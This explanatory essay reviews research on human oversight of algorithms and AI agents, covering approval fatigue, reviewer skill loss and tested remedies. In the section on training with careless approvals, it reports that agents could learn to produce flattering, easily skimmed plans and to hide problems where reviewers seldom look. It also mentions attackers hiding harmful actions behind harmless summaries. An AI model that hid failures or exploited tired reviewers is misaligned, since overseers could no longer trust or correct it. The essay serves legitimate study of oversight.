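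To address this, Green proposes that before a government agency adopts an algorithm, it should have to explain in writing why the algorithm is suitable and provide evidence that the planned oversight works. The agency could use the algorithm only after public review and approval.

A defender of the existing rules could reply that human review has purposes besides catching errors. *Putting a human in the loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2024) notes that the law also involves people to preserve human agency, accountability and legal safeguards. Even a reviewer who misses most errors can be asked to explain a decision. The people affected may then be able to contest it, and they often know things the reviewer didn't, such as where they were on the day of a crime.

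Suppose an AI makes 1,000 decisions, 20 of them wrong, and a reviewer catches three. If a fifth of the people affected by the other 17 appeal and 80% of them win, appeals correct about three more. That doubles the number of corrections, but 14 errors remain. As Green points out, many people lack the knowledge or means to appeal, and those who do appeal may already have suffered harm.

The reply is a good argument for appeals and for making someone answerable for each decision, but it doesn't justify calling a system safe just because a person checks it. It is also unfair to hold reviewers responsible for errors they had neither the time nor the information to catch.

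### An experiment on uptake and accuracy

People can be more willing to use an algorithm when a human can correct it, even if the corrections do harm. Sele and Chugunova asked 292 people in Switzerland, mostly students, to predict how American pupils had ranked in a national maths test. Participants saw nine facts about each pupil, such as their favourite subject and their family's economic status. They chose between a recommendation from a statistical model and one from another person, knowing that both were off by 15 to 20 percentiles on average. The researchers selected model and human recommendations that were almost identical.

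Participants in one group had to submit the model's recommendation unchanged if they chose to use it, and they chose it 66% of the time. In the other group, who could adjust the recommendation, this share was seven percentage points higher. These participants were also more confident in their predictions, but their average error was slightly larger, at 18.0 percentiles compared with 17.4.

They changed 63% of the recommendations, so they weren't simply approving everything. They moved the number by an average of 6.9 percentiles across all predictions. Since this increased the average error by 0.6, about 54% of the total movement must have been away from the right answer, which makes the adjustments little better or worse than guesses.

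Participants also changed the worst recommendations slightly less often than the others (60% versus 64%) and by smaller amounts. Sele and Chugunova conclude that people failed to act as an emergency brake. But the participants saw only the facts the model had used. A large error usually meant that a pupil had done surprisingly well or badly for someone with that profile, which nothing on the screen could have revealed. A teacher who knew the pupil might have done better.

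The loss of accuracy was small, and participants chose between a model and a person, not between using a model and doing without one. Even so, the experiment supports part of Green's concern, because the option to intervene made the algorithm more attractive and people more confident without improving the predictions.

### Does overseeing agents make people worse at it?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that oversight can also get worse over time because "oversight degrades the overseer". An AI agent produces plans, commands and explanations faster than anyone can read them, so people start to take shortcuts. For example, experienced developers assume that an agent will do what its plan describes, or that code is correct if it passes its tests. They also lose touch with the project and, like Bainbridge's operators, lose skills they no longer use.

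The paper argues a position and reports no new experiment. Much of the evidence concerns people who use AI rather than oversee it. One study found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, but writing an essay is different from checking an agent's commands. Other evidence comes from developers' accounts of boredom and lost concentration.

It also matters whether reviewers become less able to find errors or just make less effort, because better incentives could restore effort, but reviewers would need practice to regain lost skills. To tell the two apart, researchers could test the same reviewers on planted errors before and after several months of overseeing agents. In both tests, reviewers would have plenty of time and earn a reward for each error they found. If they did as well as before, they would still have the skill.

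Mitchell and colleagues answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns results for people to judge, while an agent takes actions that people must authorise as it works. They add that agents are improving too fast for people to keep up.

### Training on careless approvals

Poor oversight could also affect how AI is trained. Developers often train models on human feedback and may count an approved action as a success. If tired reviewers approve whatever sounds confident and is easy to skim, training will reward agents for producing more of it. Reviewers then have even less reason to read closely, and the next round of feedback is worse.

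Whether this loop occurs depends on why reviewers approve an agent's work. Suppose an agent can write either candid plans that spell out the risks or smooth summaries, and that 5% of the plans and 10% of the summaries contain a serious error. Training favours whichever kind reviewers approve more often.

| Reviewers | Candid plans approved | Smooth plans approved | Training favours |
|---|---|---|---|
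| Catch 90% of errors | 95.5% | 91.0% | Candid plans |
| Catch 15% of errors | 99.3% | 98.5% | Candid plans, but only slightly |
| Catch 15% of errors and reject 2% of sound candid plans as tedious | 97.4% | 98.5% | Smooth plans |

Carelessness alone weakens the training signal but doesn't reverse it. The signal reverses only if reviewers also prefer smooth plans for reasons unrelated to quality, though even a slight preference is enough once they catch few errors. Such a preference is plausible. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which people preferred and trusted models that flattered them, but they describe the loop only as a possibility and give no example of a model that developed this way.

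They also warn that an agent could learn which failures people are likely to notice and hide problems where nobody looks. Developers could reduce both risks by having independent auditors check a sample of approved actions before training on the approvals.

### Which remedies have researchers tested?

Mitchell and colleagues list many remedies, most taken from earlier research, but don't test any themselves. Studies of other kinds of work give some idea of which ones might help.

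| Proposal | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Make reviewers record a judgment before seeing the AI's | Mixed: no overall benefit in the heart-sound study, but Green cites two studies in which it helped |
| Ask for approval only when an action needs human judgment | Yan's participants blocked no more unwanted actions when they saw fewer requests |
| Plant known errors | Students found more targets, but only of the kinds that researchers had planted |
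| Monitor review times and how often reviewers object | In accounting software, a score based partly on speed did not separate good reviewers from bad ones |
| Monitor whether reviewers ask for more information when stakes rise | A new idea, with no test reported |
| Give reviewers breaks | Helped in Mackworth's clock task, but made no clear difference to Swedish nurses or to baggage screeners in a laboratory |
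| Rotate people between tasks, or between work with and without AI | No test reported |
| Have reviewers regularly do the work without AI | No test reported |

Planted errors are the most useful remedy to start with, because employers can use them to test the others. For example, an employer could assign half the reviewers to practise without AI one day a week, then compare the share of planted errors each group catches after six months. The benefit would have to be large enough to justify the lost time.

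Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance and that employers could use the data to judge staff. Reviewers may then change their behaviour to suit the measure. For example, if a manager tracks the time spent on each approval, a reviewer can leave the request open while doing something else.

Extra steps before approval may be unpopular too, as early evidence suggests people dislike systems that reduce their reliance on AI. This gives companies that sell agents a commercial reason to leave those steps out. Mitchell and colleagues also propose removing targets for the volume of work and choosing reviewers who don't benefit from an approval. The paper reports no trial of either proposal, but Robodebt shows why they might be needed.

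### What companies say about approving every action

Some developers have concluded that people can't review everything an agent does. The Singapore Consensus is a report on AI safety research with more than 100 contributors from companies, governments and universities. In its companion report on agents, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) write that as agents carry out longer chains of actions, approving each action becomes "impossible" for humans.

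They draw partly on companies' responses to a US government consultation. Microsoft argued that agents should refer only high-impact or uncertain actions to a person. Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine, and Anthropic both identified approval fatigue as a core weakness. Researchers at Google DeepMind expect attackers to exploit it, for example by wearing reviewers down with requests or hiding a harmful action behind a harmless summary.

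These companies sell agents, which are more attractive when they interrupt people less. But their view fits the evidence from coding agents, where people approved most of the dangerous commands. It is also compatible with Article 14, which requires that people be able to intervene, not that they approve every step. In any case, an ordinary coding agent isn't on the Act's list of high-risk uses.

Bengio and colleagues recommend matching human involvement to the risk of an action and how easily someone can undo it. OpenAI's web-browsing agent Operator asks for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences, requires the user to watch while it works on sensitive sites such as email, and refuses some risky tasks. Singapore's guidance for AI agents calls for human approval of high-stakes, irreversible or unusual actions, and lets users add their own limits.

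People may also find other ways to supervise. Anthropic found that experienced users let its agents act without approval more often, but also interrupted them more often. This suggests that these users had not simply stopped paying attention, although it doesn't show whether the interruptions came in time to prevent harm.

Bengio and colleagues also suggest giving more freedom to agents that have proved reliable. This is reasonable if reliability is measured by something other than the approval log, because an agent also looks reliable in that log when its reviewers miss most of its errors.
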